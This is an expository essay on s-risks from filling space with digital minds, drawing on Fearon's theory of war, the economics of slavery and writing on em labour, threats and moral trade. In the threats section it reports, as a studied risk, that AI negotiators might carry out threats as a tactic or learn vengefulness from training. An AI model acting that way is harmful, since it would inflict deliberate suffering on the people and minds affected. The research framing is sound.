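# Suffering risks of populating space with autonomous digital civilizations

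## Two ways to fill space with digital minds

A digital mind is one that runs on computing hardware and is assumed to be capable of good and bad experiences. Writers on the long-term future often expect such minds to outnumber biological ones if civilization spreads beyond Earth. One reason, given in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, is that digital minds would be cheaper to create than animals or people and easier to design for happiness. If someone reserved part of the matter and energy in space for digital minds, those minds could form societies that run their own affairs. Alternatively, whoever controls the resources could decide in advance which experiences are worth having and build machinery to produce them.

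An autonomous digital civilization, or free civilization for short, is a society of digital minds that sets its own ends, makes its own laws and decides which new minds to create. It need not be kind or democratic. "Free" here means independent of outside control, and some minds inside the society may have very little freedom.

Controlled welfare production is the use of resources to run experiences that a designer has chosen, under a fixed design that the minds involved cannot change. The experiences can be complex, such as long lives full of friendship and discovery, as long as the minds living them have no control over the design. The extreme case is hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. A designer of hedonium would leave out memory, language and plans wherever they use energy without adding pleasure.

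Many arrangements fall between these poles, as two invented cases illustrate. In a designed society with fixed laws, the founders write a constitution, list the kinds of mind that may exist and make both permanent. The inhabitants choose their friends and their work, but can never repeal a law or create a kind of mind not on the list. In a free society with a few outside limits, the inhabitants make whatever laws they like, but an outside authority blocks a few acts, such as creating minds to torture them. The cases differ in how much the inhabitants can change about their world once it is running.

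### Where the choice comes up

Few texts pose the choice in these terms, but it is implicit in proposals to divide the cosmos between people who disagree about what is valuable. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The first group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach. Each side gets a future close to the best it can imagine, because one galaxy is plenty for a common-sense utopia, whereas a total utilitarian values each additional galaxy about as much as the last.

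Forethought's example doesn't specify how the minds in either region would govern themselves, so matching the regions to free civilizations and controlled production requires inference. It is easy to infer that the Milky Way would hold free civilizations, since people with very different outlooks already value autonomy. Whether the other galaxies would hold controlled production depends on what well-being is. Forethought expects that a life increasingly optimised for pleasure may come to resemble undifferentiated bliss with few meaningful preferences, which is close to hedonium. A utilitarian who cares about satisfied preferences would build something else. The division also need not be clean, because people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree on a single society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. However, Forethought doubts that such hybrids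 help much when each side has a highly specific ideal and wants as much of it as possible.

The philosopher David Pearce draws a sharper contrast in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*. Classical utilitarianism seems to impose a duty to launch a utilitronium "shockwave", in which self-replicating probes convert the Galaxy, and then its neighbours, into utilitronium (another name for hedonium) at nearly the speed of light. Pearce contrasts this with life animated by "gradients of intelligent bliss", in which minds always feel better than people do now but still feel better at some moments than at others. This variation matters because, on Pearce's account, intelligence depends on sensitivity to what is going well or badly, and a uniformly rewarding state provides no such information.

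Pearce also explains why utilitronium appeals to almost no one. People expect that the bliss would not be *theirs*, because none of their memories or values would survive the conversion. As a compromise, he proposes sending the shockwave outward while sparing an island of minds living on gradients of bliss. He presumes that most objectors would care about the converted matter as little as they care about a rock on the far side of the moon.

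This compromise seems to roughly combine the two arrangements, with a free civilization on the island and controlled production everywhere else. The match is only rough because Pearce's contrast concerns how minds feel, while the choice between free civilizations and controlled production concerns who decides. A designer could impose gradients of bliss through a fixed design, and a free civilization might choose to keep ordinary pain. The comparison with the moon rock also assumes that the utilitronium works as intended. If the converted matter suffered instead, its distance from the island would not make the suffering less bad, and perhaps nobody on the island would find out.

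### Suffering risks

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses a relative definition, under which the suffering must be significant compared with the future suffering that one should expect and could influence. If enormous future suffering is already expected, a further disaster might cause many times more suffering than Earth has seen so far and still be too small to count under the relative definition. From here on, "s-risk" has Sotala and Gloor's meaning, because past suffering on Earth is an easier benchmark to hold fixed.

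Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of bad outcome. One is an *astronomical suffering outcome*, in which, at some point in time, a fraction of the population endures hellish suffering and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's past. Everyone else may be flourishing. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, but the unhappy beings outnumber the people alive today by more than a thousand trillion to one.

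The other two outcomes depend on the balance of happy and unhappy lives. Sotala and Gloor use a simplified calculus in which a predominantly happy life scores +1, a predominantly unhappy life −1 and non-existence 0. A *net suffering outcome* occurs if, at some time t, the number of unhappy lives, U(t), is greater than the number of happy lives, H(t). For example, a hypothetical settlement of four trillion happy minds and six trillion unhappy ones scores −2 trillion. The net suffering may be temporary. If the settlement reforms and a hundred trillion happy lives follow, with no more unhappy ones, the total over all time is +98 trillion.

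A *pan-generational net suffering outcome* occurs if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across everyone who will ever live. If the same settlement kept its ratio of six unhappy lives to four happy ones for ten generations and then ended, it would have produced 60 trillion unhappy lives and 40 trillion happy ones. The net total would be −20 trillion, with no later era to make up the loss.

This calculus counts individuals and ignores the intensity of their experiences, so a population that is mostly a little miserable scores the same as one that is mostly in torment. A small colony could also meet the test for net suffering while falling far short of an s-risk. Only the astronomical outcome includes severity and scale in its definition. It is also the easiest to overlook, because a civilization can produce it while the great majority of its members live well. Moral views differ on whether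 their happiness could make up for the suffering.

### Causes

Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering sorts s-risks by cause into incidental, agential and natural ones, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide uses his categories.

Incidental s-risks arise when an agent wants something else and one of the most efficient ways to get it involves suffering. The guide's historical model is slavery, since slaveholders mostly wanted labour and gave no moral weight to the people they enslaved. A spacefaring civilization might likewise force vast numbers of digital beings to do its computing. These workers would be subordinate minds, meaning minds that others create, own or run and that have no effective say over their treatment. A civilization might also run simulations of evolving life so detailed that the simulated animals feel pain. Those animals would be suffering subprocesses,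 parts of a larger computation that suffer although nobody meant them to be minds. The guide also includes a biological case, in which settlers who love wild nature seed other planets with it, including predators and parasites.

Agential s-risks involve intent. A sadistic ruler might gain lasting power, a society might punish offenders without limit, or one party to a conflict might carry out a threat to cause suffering. The guide also classes near misses as agential. In a near miss, a system comes close to its designer's good aim but errs in a way that produces suffering. This classification is debatable because it depends on whose intention counts. A machine with a mistaken idea of happiness could deliberately fill a galaxy with minds in agony even though its designer wanted the opposite.

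Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. The standard example is animals on other planets suffering from hunger and disease, as wild animals do on Earth. These risks matter less to the choice between free civilizations and controlled production, because both fill space with minds that somebody made. They still matter a little, because a free civilization that found such a planet could decide to help or to leave nature alone, while a fixed production design would help only if its designer had anticipated the case.

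### How many minds there could be

Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, or ten trillion trillion, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's estimate that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. Bostrom divided the computing power that a star's energy might sustain by the computing power that a human mind might need. Both quantities are guesses, but even if they are off by a large factor, a very low rate of severe suffering could still affect an enormous number of minds. If only one mind in a billion around one star suffered severely, there would be 10¹⁶ sufferers, over a million times the number of people now alive. If a mind needed a thousand times more computing power than Bostrom assumed, there would still be 10¹³ sufferers, more than a thousand for every living person.

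Forecasts for the coming decades involve far smaller numbers. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create them, with 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad also asked, supposing the first digital mind were a machine-learning system that arrived by 2040, how long digital minds would take to match the collective welfare capacity of various numbers of humans, meaning their total capacity to benefit or come to harm. The median answers were five years to match a billion humans and ten years to match a trillion. Some respondents expected much slower growth, so the mean answer for a trillion was almost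 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

The respondents disagreed about whether these lives would be good. On a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, with 4 as neutral, the median answer was 5, and about a fifth expected a negative balance. The reasons for optimism included that digital minds could be deliberately designed to be happy, which is the hope behind controlled welfare production, and that they could modify themselves, which a free civilization could allow but a fixed design would rule out. The pessimists pointed to mistreatment, suffering during training, and designers who neglect welfare.

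In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a newer estimate written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Derek Shiller (2026) projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He uses the term more loosely than Caviola and Saad do, for systems with enough observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence. He leaves open whether all, some or none of these systems feel anything, so his figures describe candidates for moral concern.

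### The condition on which the argument rests

Whether digital minds can suffer is unsettled. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a model that combines a person's confidence in rival theories of consciousness with evidence about a particular system. When they applied it to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They say the spread shows how much the assumptions matter, and warn against reading it as a measured range. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If consciousness does require life, neither hedonium made of computer chips nor the citizens of a digital civilization would feel anything.

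Surveys show the same division. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a recent survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants, that also asked which groups have some conscious members. Only 6% of respondents chose current AI systems and 39% chose future ones, though the survey had no "don't know" option. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarises a larger survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. Their median estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25% and 30%.

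The comparison between free civilizations and controlled welfare production therefore depends on the assumption that digital minds can have good and bad experiences. If they can, the question is which arrangement would carry the greater risk of suffering.

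## Conflict and threats between free civilizations

Free civilizations that share a region of space would each decide how to treat the others, with no authority above them to settle disputes. Some disputes would be over matter and energy that two civilizations both want, and a war would destroy part of what the two sides hope to gain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war, because whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and skip the fighting. Fearon argues that the lack of a world government explains why war is possible, but not why two rational parties would fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war.

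### Why rational parties might fight

An invented example shows how much room for a deal there can be. Suppose civilizations A and B both want a cluster of 100 uninhabited star systems, the winner of a war would take the whole cluster, and A has a 60% chance of winning. In the war, A would suffer losses equivalent to 15 systems and B losses equivalent to 10. After subtracting these losses, A's average gain from fighting is worth 60 − 15 = 45 systems, and B's is worth 40 − 10 = 30. Both do better with any division that gives A more than 45 systems and B more than 30, so A's share could be anywhere between 45 and 70.

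More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be A's and B's losses from the fighting itself, as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share, x, satisfies p − a < x < p + b. The range is as wide as these losses combined, so some deal is always available if fighting causes losses, the parties can divide the prize, and neither side enjoys gambling or fighting for its own sake.

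Fearon gives two main reasons why the parties might still fail to agree. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak, which would give A a 90% chance of winning, or strong, which would give A only 30%. A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 systems from war, so it will never let A have more than 40. A weak B expects 10 − 10 = 0 and will accept almost any offer. If A asks for just under 40 systems, it gets them whether B is weak or strong. If A asks for 99, a weak B gives in, but a strong B fights and A ends up with an average of 30 − 15 = 15. The average of 99 and 15 is 57, so A does better by asking for 99, despite the 50% chance of war. A strong B can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

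The other reason is that a party may be unable to commit to a deal. In the first example, suppose that A is growing and that its chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% over the next thousand years. B could then expect nothing from a war, so A could demand nearly the whole cluster. A can offer generous terms today, even all 100 systems, but it can't stop its future government from taking them back. If a victory now would settle the matter permanently, B may prefer to fight while a war is still worth 30 systems to it. On Fearon's account, A's inability to commit causes such a preventive war, and its growth alone would not be enough.

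*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this account to present-day states and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as those states compete over advanced AI. The problem might be even harder for digital civilizations, because a population that can copy itself could grow as fast as it can build hardware, so the balance of power could shift quickly.

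An indivisible prize, such as the black hole at the centre of a galaxy, is a third possible reason for war. Fearon finds it less convincing because the parties could take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser with something else. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance would match the odds of war with almost none of the destruction. However, the loser might refuse to honour the result, which fits Powell's (2006) conclusion that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

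Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Such wars matter here because the rulers of a free civilization might send subordinate minds to fight. If the rulers of A and B each felt only a tenth of the costs in the first example, the range of deals both preferred to war would shrink from 45–70 systems to 58.5–61. A small misjudgement could then put an offer outside that range.

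### Why space might make war more likely

In a 2018 article, Phil Torres argues that a catastrophic war in space is likely enough to justify extreme caution about settling it. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a commentary on the article, Torres draws on international relations theory and the study of war to conclude that any delay in colonization is desirable and that longer delays are better.

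*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) examines this case alongside similar ones by Daniel Deudney and by Kovic. The main worries Torres and Deudney share are that settlements without a common government would have new opportunities for war, and that populations living far apart would become alien to one another in their bodies, cultures and ideologies. Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) adds four dangers: technology for deflecting asteroids could also aim them at a target, settlers might drop existing restraints on dangerous technologies, totalitarian rule might become easier, and new technologies might bring unforeseen hazards. Deudney is writing about expansion within the solar system, so his argument applies to other stars only by extension.

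Gottlieb uses an estimate by Kevin Kohler to show why a common government might be impossible. Kohler infers from the history of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires that a government can hold its territory together only if messages arrive within about three months and an army within about six. Gottlieb therefore puts the edge of governable space at around six light-months from the capital. Mars is well inside this limit, but Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away.

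Generalizing from four human empires to digital minds is a big leap, and the error could go either way. They might be willing to wait decades for a reply. But they might also think a thousand times faster than people, in which case a message from Proxima Centauri would seem to them to take more than four thousand years.

Gabriel Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, restates the worry that settlers around another star could drift away from their home civilization in ideology and technology, and that after a few million years their descendants might return with better weapons and wipe it out. Settling many systems protects a civilization against a single astronomical disaster, but Harry thinks the danger of conflict outweighs this benefit, because astronomical events are predictable and the development of civilizations is not. This argument seems too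 quick, because the same unpredictability means nobody can be confident that distant civilizations will attack.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Ćirković accepts that suffering risks belong in any strategy for space but calls Torres's Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Gottlieb is more sympathetic, but he insists on comparing each danger with what would happen if everyone stayed on Earth. People on Earth may also modify themselves into something alien, and distance could protect everyone else from risky experiments. Settlements might also prevent more natural asteroid impacts than the number they deliberately cause, because asteroid defence would work better from many bases. Gottlieb still thinks war between diverging settlements may be a real problem. He illustrates it with *The Expanse* novels, in which people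 from the asteroid belt come to see Earth's population as less than human and eventually bombard the planet.

In Kovic's example, which involves no war, ten billion people on Earth live about as well as people do today, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and half a million on Mars are in even worse health. Gottlieb replies that most moral theories would still favour settling both planets, as long as the settlers' lives are worth living. He also counts an outcome as a suffering catastrophe only if lives are vastly worse *on the whole* than they would otherwise have been. Under Sotala and Gloor's definition of an astronomical suffering outcome, a large enough tormented minority is sufficient.

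### Attack and defence between the stars

The distances that rule out a common government also make attacks harder. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a well-prepared defender would have a strong advantage in a war between galaxies, and Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has presented the case in detail. They imagine a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart, in which each side commands the energy of its entire galaxy and neither can break the known laws of physics.

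Lasers are one of the attacker's three kinds of weapon, and they arrive without warning. By Wiblin's figures, a galaxy's worth of them could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would see a target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could still hit a star or a planet on a predictable orbit, but a habitat that changed course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

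Projectiles travelling near the speed of light can correct their course in flight. But they are slower than light, so at 90% of light speed they would give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning. The defender only needs to push a projectile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. Invasion fleets are the weakest option because they have to slow down at their destination, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years.

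To benefit from these advantages, a civilization would have to spread over billions of moving habitats and maintain a huge network of sensors. Wiblin notes that this arrangement uses energy less efficiently than fixed collectors around stars, so the civilization would sacrifice energy for safety even in peacetime. *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline, lists the costs of peace as a separate reason why rational actors might fight. A civilization might choose war if deterring a rival forever would take more resources than defeating it once.

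Millidge allows for two exceptions, in which an attacker hates the other civilization enough to ignore the cost or attacks a young one before it has dispersed. He also says that he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about specific points. An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, claims that several steps in his argument fail but grants that his main conclusion may still hold. For example, it disputes the idea of sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, because the black hole's gravity would focus light onto them.

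Branwen (*Colder wars*, 2009) reaches the opposite conclusion about a cold war in space, arguing that every system would be open to surprise attack from many directions, especially by asteroids. Fortifications would be impossible, and the victim would be unable to strike back and might never learn who attacked it.

Branwen and Millidge disagree partly because they consider different situations. Branwen considers targets that can't move out of the way, while Millidge considers defenders that have had time to scatter across a galaxy. Many free civilizations might fall between these cases, as neighbours within one galaxy. If the arithmetic of the Andromeda case also applies between the Sun and Proxima Centauri, a projectile at 90% of light speed would give less than six months' warning, and an attacker using a laser would need to predict a target's movements over only about eight years. The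 defender would still have its industry nearby but much less time to use it, so the case for defence is weaker for neighbouring stars than for neighbouring galaxies.

If defence has the advantage, conquest is rarely worthwhile, and Wiblin expects a stable arrangement in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. That would mean less war, but it would also make early mistakes very hard to undo. If a civilization depended on the suffering of subordinate minds, outsiders who wanted to rescue those minds would face the same obstacles as a conqueror.

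Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense also affect the risk of conflict. Brad Townsend argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that states wrongly believe attackers have the advantage in Earth's orbit, which leads them to reject ways of reassuring one another and makes an arms race more likely. Civilizations around different stars could make the same mistake, and they would have only old information to correct it with.

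### Threats

A strong defence would not protect a civilization from extortion. An invader has to cross space and overcome the defender, but an extortionist can cause harm in its own territory and only needs the victim to know about it. Extortion may also be a more serious source of suffering than invasion. A long war might bring captivity and forced service, but a weapon that destroys a habitat in a fraction of a second kills the inhabitants before they can feel much. An extortionist carrying out a threat against someone who cares about suffering would cause suffering deliberately.

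Threats are easier to understand after considering what Forethought calls moral trade, an exchange in which at least one party wants to make the world better. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

In Forethought's example of a threat, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been if Alice had never existed.

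In practice, it may be hard to tell a trade from a threat. If a civilization runs factories full of suffering minds because their work is useful, and a neighbour pays it to stop, this looks like a trade. But if the civilization built the factories in the hope of being paid to close them, its offer to close them is a threat. The neighbour may have no way to find out why the civilization built them, and each payment could encourage others to build more.

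Both trades and threats exploit differences in what people care about. A minority who care about digital minds might persuade an indifferent majority to treat those minds much better with little sacrifice. But the majority could also demand resources from the minority in return for not treating the minds worse. Forethought adds that people with the right moral values may be less willing to make threats. They could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

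An operator of controlled welfare production that cared about suffering everywhere would also be an obvious target for threats from any indifferent neighbour. The danger depends on the number of independent powers and the differences between their values, so dividing space between free civilizations and controlled production would not remove it. A singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, would face no outside threats unless it met aliens.

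Once the victim has refused, carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. The threatener may still do it, for the reasons that Fearon gives for war. It may have committed itself in advance to make the threat credible. The victim may think the threatener is bluffing, or may refuse on principle because giving in would invite more threats. Policies that make sense for each side can together produce an outcome that neither wanted.

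Forethought warns that threats that are carried out could destroy most of the future's value, even if they used only a small share of resources. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of resources go to flourishing lives and 1% to carrying out threats, and that each unit of resources used for flourishing adds one unit of value. If each unit used for threats subtracts one unit of value, the total is 99 − 1 = 98. If it subtracts a hundred, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than nothing. The second case could arise because severe suffering matters more than happiness, a point on which moral views differ, or because it takes fewer resources to produce.

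This warning doesn't include a probability estimate. Forethought says it hasn't looked deeply into threats, and that there is very little public writing about them because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. The case for concern therefore rests mostly on how much could go wrong, with little evidence about how often it would.

### Can agreements prevent war and extortion?

One reason for hope is that advanced civilizations would have a lot to gain from trade. They might value different places, want resources at different times or accept different risks, and they could employ enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates to look for deals. Wiblin points out that even an ideological attacker might lose less by negotiating for what it wants than by fighting for it.

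The gains from trade would be smaller between civilizations that want similar things. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably gain more from trading with Claudia than with the other, because no single act of worship satisfies them both. The terms of any deal depend on what would happen without one, and a threat improves the threatener's terms by making that outcome worse for the victim.

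Forethought also suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would solve commitment problems directly. In the example of the growing civilization, A could bind its future government to leave B's share alone, and B would have no reason to attack early. However, a technology that makes promises believable might also make threats believable, because an extortionist could bind itself to carry them out.

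The parties could try to outlaw threats, but Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. It doesn't explain why, but some obstacles are clear. A civilization that cares little about suffering has less to fear from threats and more to gain from making them, so it might demand large concessions in return for agreeing to a ban. The parties would also have to agree on which offers count as threats, and enforcement would be slow across star systems.

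Other proposals would change how the negotiators behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues that conflicts between AI systems could cause astronomical suffering even if none of the systems wanted suffering for its own sake. An AI might cause harm as a tactic when negotiations fail. If advanced AIs act roughly as game theory predicts, Fearon's reasons for war would apply to them too. Training could add to the danger by favouring AIs that like to retaliate, or by teaching them to imitate the vengefulness in human writing.

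One approach in the guide is to let the parties disclose private information so they don't have to gamble on it. In the earlier example, a strong B could let A inspect its defences if A first made a binding promise not to exploit what it learned. A would then ask for a little under 40 systems instead of 99 and end up with more than the 15 it could expect from the war. B would also do slightly better than by fighting. A weak B would gain nothing from an inspection, so its refusal would reveal its weakness.

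A second approach uses *safe Pareto improvements*, which are ways of delegating decisions so that every party prefers the result to the default outcome. One version gives an AI a surrogate goal. A civilization might train its AI negotiator to care about some harmless event as much as it cares about suffering, hoping that extortionists would threaten to cause that event instead. If they then carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. Extortionists would have to believe that the surrogate goal was genuine, and the negotiator would have to respond to threats against it just as it would to threats of suffering. Otherwise extortionists would have a reason to threaten suffering again.

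Some conflicts could remain even if both sides were honest and could keep their promises. According to the guide, AIs may hold different but reasonable ideas of fairness, so each could reject an offer that the other considers generous. AI companies might reduce this risk by coordinating, since independently trained systems are more likely to have incompatible bargaining standards. Civilizations that had developed apart for millions of years might have even less in common.

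## Exploitation of subordinate minds inside a free civilization

A civilization can govern itself while some of its minds have no freedom. The Roman Empire answered to no outside power, yet about a tenth of its people were slaves, according to *The Future of Slavery* on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. A free civilization of digital minds could likewise have citizens who make the laws and subordinate minds who have no say in them.

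### What makes digital minds easy to exploit

Slaveholders often had trouble replacing the people they worked to death. Hanson explains that for most of history raising a child took too long to be a good investment, so slave populations usually shrank until a war brought new captives. Owners of digital minds would not have to wait for replacements. Shulman and Bostrom explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that software is quick to copy wherever there is hardware to run it, and that an owner who deletes a mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition. Hanson accepts that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy.

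Whoever runs the hardware can also control what a mind perceives. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of digital workers who agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. Workers in an unusual situation suspect that it is simulated, so they behave especially loyally. An owner could use the same technique on slaves without their consent, and a slave who saw a chance to escape would have to wonder whether it was a test.

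A digital mind can't leave its machine unless someone sends its data elsewhere. Backups make escape even harder, because the owner could restart a mind that had deleted itself.

Outsiders might notice nothing, because a computer full of tormented minds can look like any other computer. The harm could also happen fast. Hanson's digital workers typically run at a thousand times human speed, so one of them would experience two days of torture as about five and a half years. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed broadly expected the human public to significantly underestimate how much digital minds can benefit or suffer. Digital citizens might be better judges, at least of minds built like their own.

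### Labour

Most of the debate about digital workers concerns brain emulations, or "ems", programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, considers an economy in which investors own emulated workers and can adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. The investors want the highest return, so the workers' happiness depends on which mood makes them most productive.

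Surveys of human happiness offer some encouragement. In those Bostrom cites, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, so moderate happiness may make people effective. But he warns that moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit emulated office workers. Cheerfulness may have spread among humans because it signaled good health and good standing in the group. In that case, people are happier than their work requires, and an investor could profit by making emulated workers less happy. Joyful workers might also be more prone to fanciful ideas, and anxious ones more focused on avoiding mistakes.

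Sotala and Gloor describe Barbara Fredrickson's psychological theory, which could explain such a result. It holds that negative emotions push a person towards a specific response, as fear does towards escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. A ruler who wanted obedient workers with narrow tasks might have little use for exploration or friendship, so the workers could have many negative emotions and hardly any positive ones.

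Bostrom compares the worst case to running on a steep treadmill with no break until death, 49 years away. He doesn't predict this outcome, but says nobody knows enough to rule it out. If workers were most productive when joyfully eager, the same economy could be close to paradise, with workers living in virtual mountaintop palaces and never falling ill.

Hanson expects something closer to the second picture. His ems are poor, since competition drives almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em, and they work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. But they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. Most ems are copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people, who tend to be conscientious, agreeable and free of neurosis. He concludes that most ems would find their lives worth living, because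 productive people are happier.

The two forecasts rest on different assumptions about how far owners can alter a mind. Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood to allow more than a limited set of changes, so ems keep a human psychology in which happiness and productivity go together. Bostrom assumes that owners can set mood directly, in which case human psychology is a poor guide to how workers would feel. Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson gives no reason to expect happy workers if economic pressure stops favoring well-being. Hanson also suggests that the em era might last only a year or two of calendar time. Even if he is right about the first ems, a civilization that lasts for millions of years would have time to learn how to redesign its workers.

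Even a small effect of mood on productivity could give owners a strong incentive to keep digital workers anxious. Suppose a worker costs 99 units a day to run, and that a contented worker produces 100 units while an anxious one produces 102. The anxious worker's output is 2% higher, but the owner's profit is 3 units instead of 1. If the outputs were reversed, the owner would have the same incentive to keep workers contented. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, or whether the answer would be the same for every job.

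Bostrom adds that advanced AI may have a motivation system with no equivalent of pleasure or pain, and that competition could eventually replace conscious workers with unconscious ones. That would eliminate any suffering among workers, along with any happiness.

### Would the workers be slaves?

A mind's owner might use pain as well as mood to get work done. Caplan (2016), an economist who disagrees with much of Hanson's forecast, argues that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. He expects most humans to feel little sympathy for ems, so the law would not protect them. An employer could then put a few dozen copies of a worker under life-or-death pressure to find out how much the worker can do, and threaten every later copy with horrible pain for doing less. Employers would choose docile people to copy, so organized rebellion would be unlikely. In an earlier post on Econlib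 (2016), he asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of humble workaholics content to serve. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards the scenario as a great outcome for humans, but if ems were conscious, it could lead to an s-risk.

Hanson's reply starts from the economics of slavery. Owners relied on the threat of pain for work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton. When the work was complex, or sabotage was easy, they more often gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of their earnings. Most em jobs would be complex, so he expects control through pain to be inefficient. On Econlib, he adds that the slaves of Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for high productivity, despite the free use of pain.

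Low wages would also leave slaveholders with little profit. If an em cost 100 units to run and could earn 101 as a free worker, an owner could make at most one unit, and would lose money if guarding the em cost more than that. A reader commenting on the Overcoming Bias post suggested that the owner could get around this by training one em with severe punishments, copying it many times, and only pretending that the punishments will continue. Each copy would then account for only a tiny part of the training cost.

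Hanson has the stronger argument about most workers, but an s-risk doesn't require most workers to suffer. He grants that full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs, because "the em world is big, with many corners". He puts the share of people in slavery today at about 0.3%, mostly in debt bondage. Not every enslaved mind would suffer severely, but with perhaps 10²⁵ minds around a single star, even a tiny fraction of 0.3% would be an enormous number of victims.

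### Entertainment

Citizens might create minds for fun as well as for work. Sotala and Gloor imagine huge online games set in simulated wars, where the computer-controlled characters are sentient and exist only for players to hurt. A player today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in one game. If ten billion citizens each played one game with 5,000 sentient opponents, there would be 50 trillion victims.

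Hanson expects active, intelligent characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds. This is plausible in a society where almost everyone is poor, because a character with a human-like mind might need as much hardware as a paid worker. Such characters would be easier to afford in a civilization that limited copying and kept its citizens rich. Wealth could therefore make cruel games affordable even as it reduced the pressure to exploit workers.

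How much suffering games would cause also depends on whether a convincing character has to feel anything. An actor can play a wounded soldier without being in pain, and a single unfeeling program might be able to play an entire army. If such programs were as convincing as sentient characters and cheaper to run, most game designers would have no reason to create characters that can suffer. The remaining danger would come from players who wanted real victims and from designers who didn't realise their characters were sentient.

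### Cruelty and punishment

An owner who only wants profit has no reason to cause more suffering than the work requires, but a sadist or a vengeful ruler does. Sotala and Gloor point out that public cruelty has been popular entertainment in many societies, and that many people still want criminals to suffer severely. Better technology could let a society keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, or heal a slave's injuries so that someone could inflict them again.

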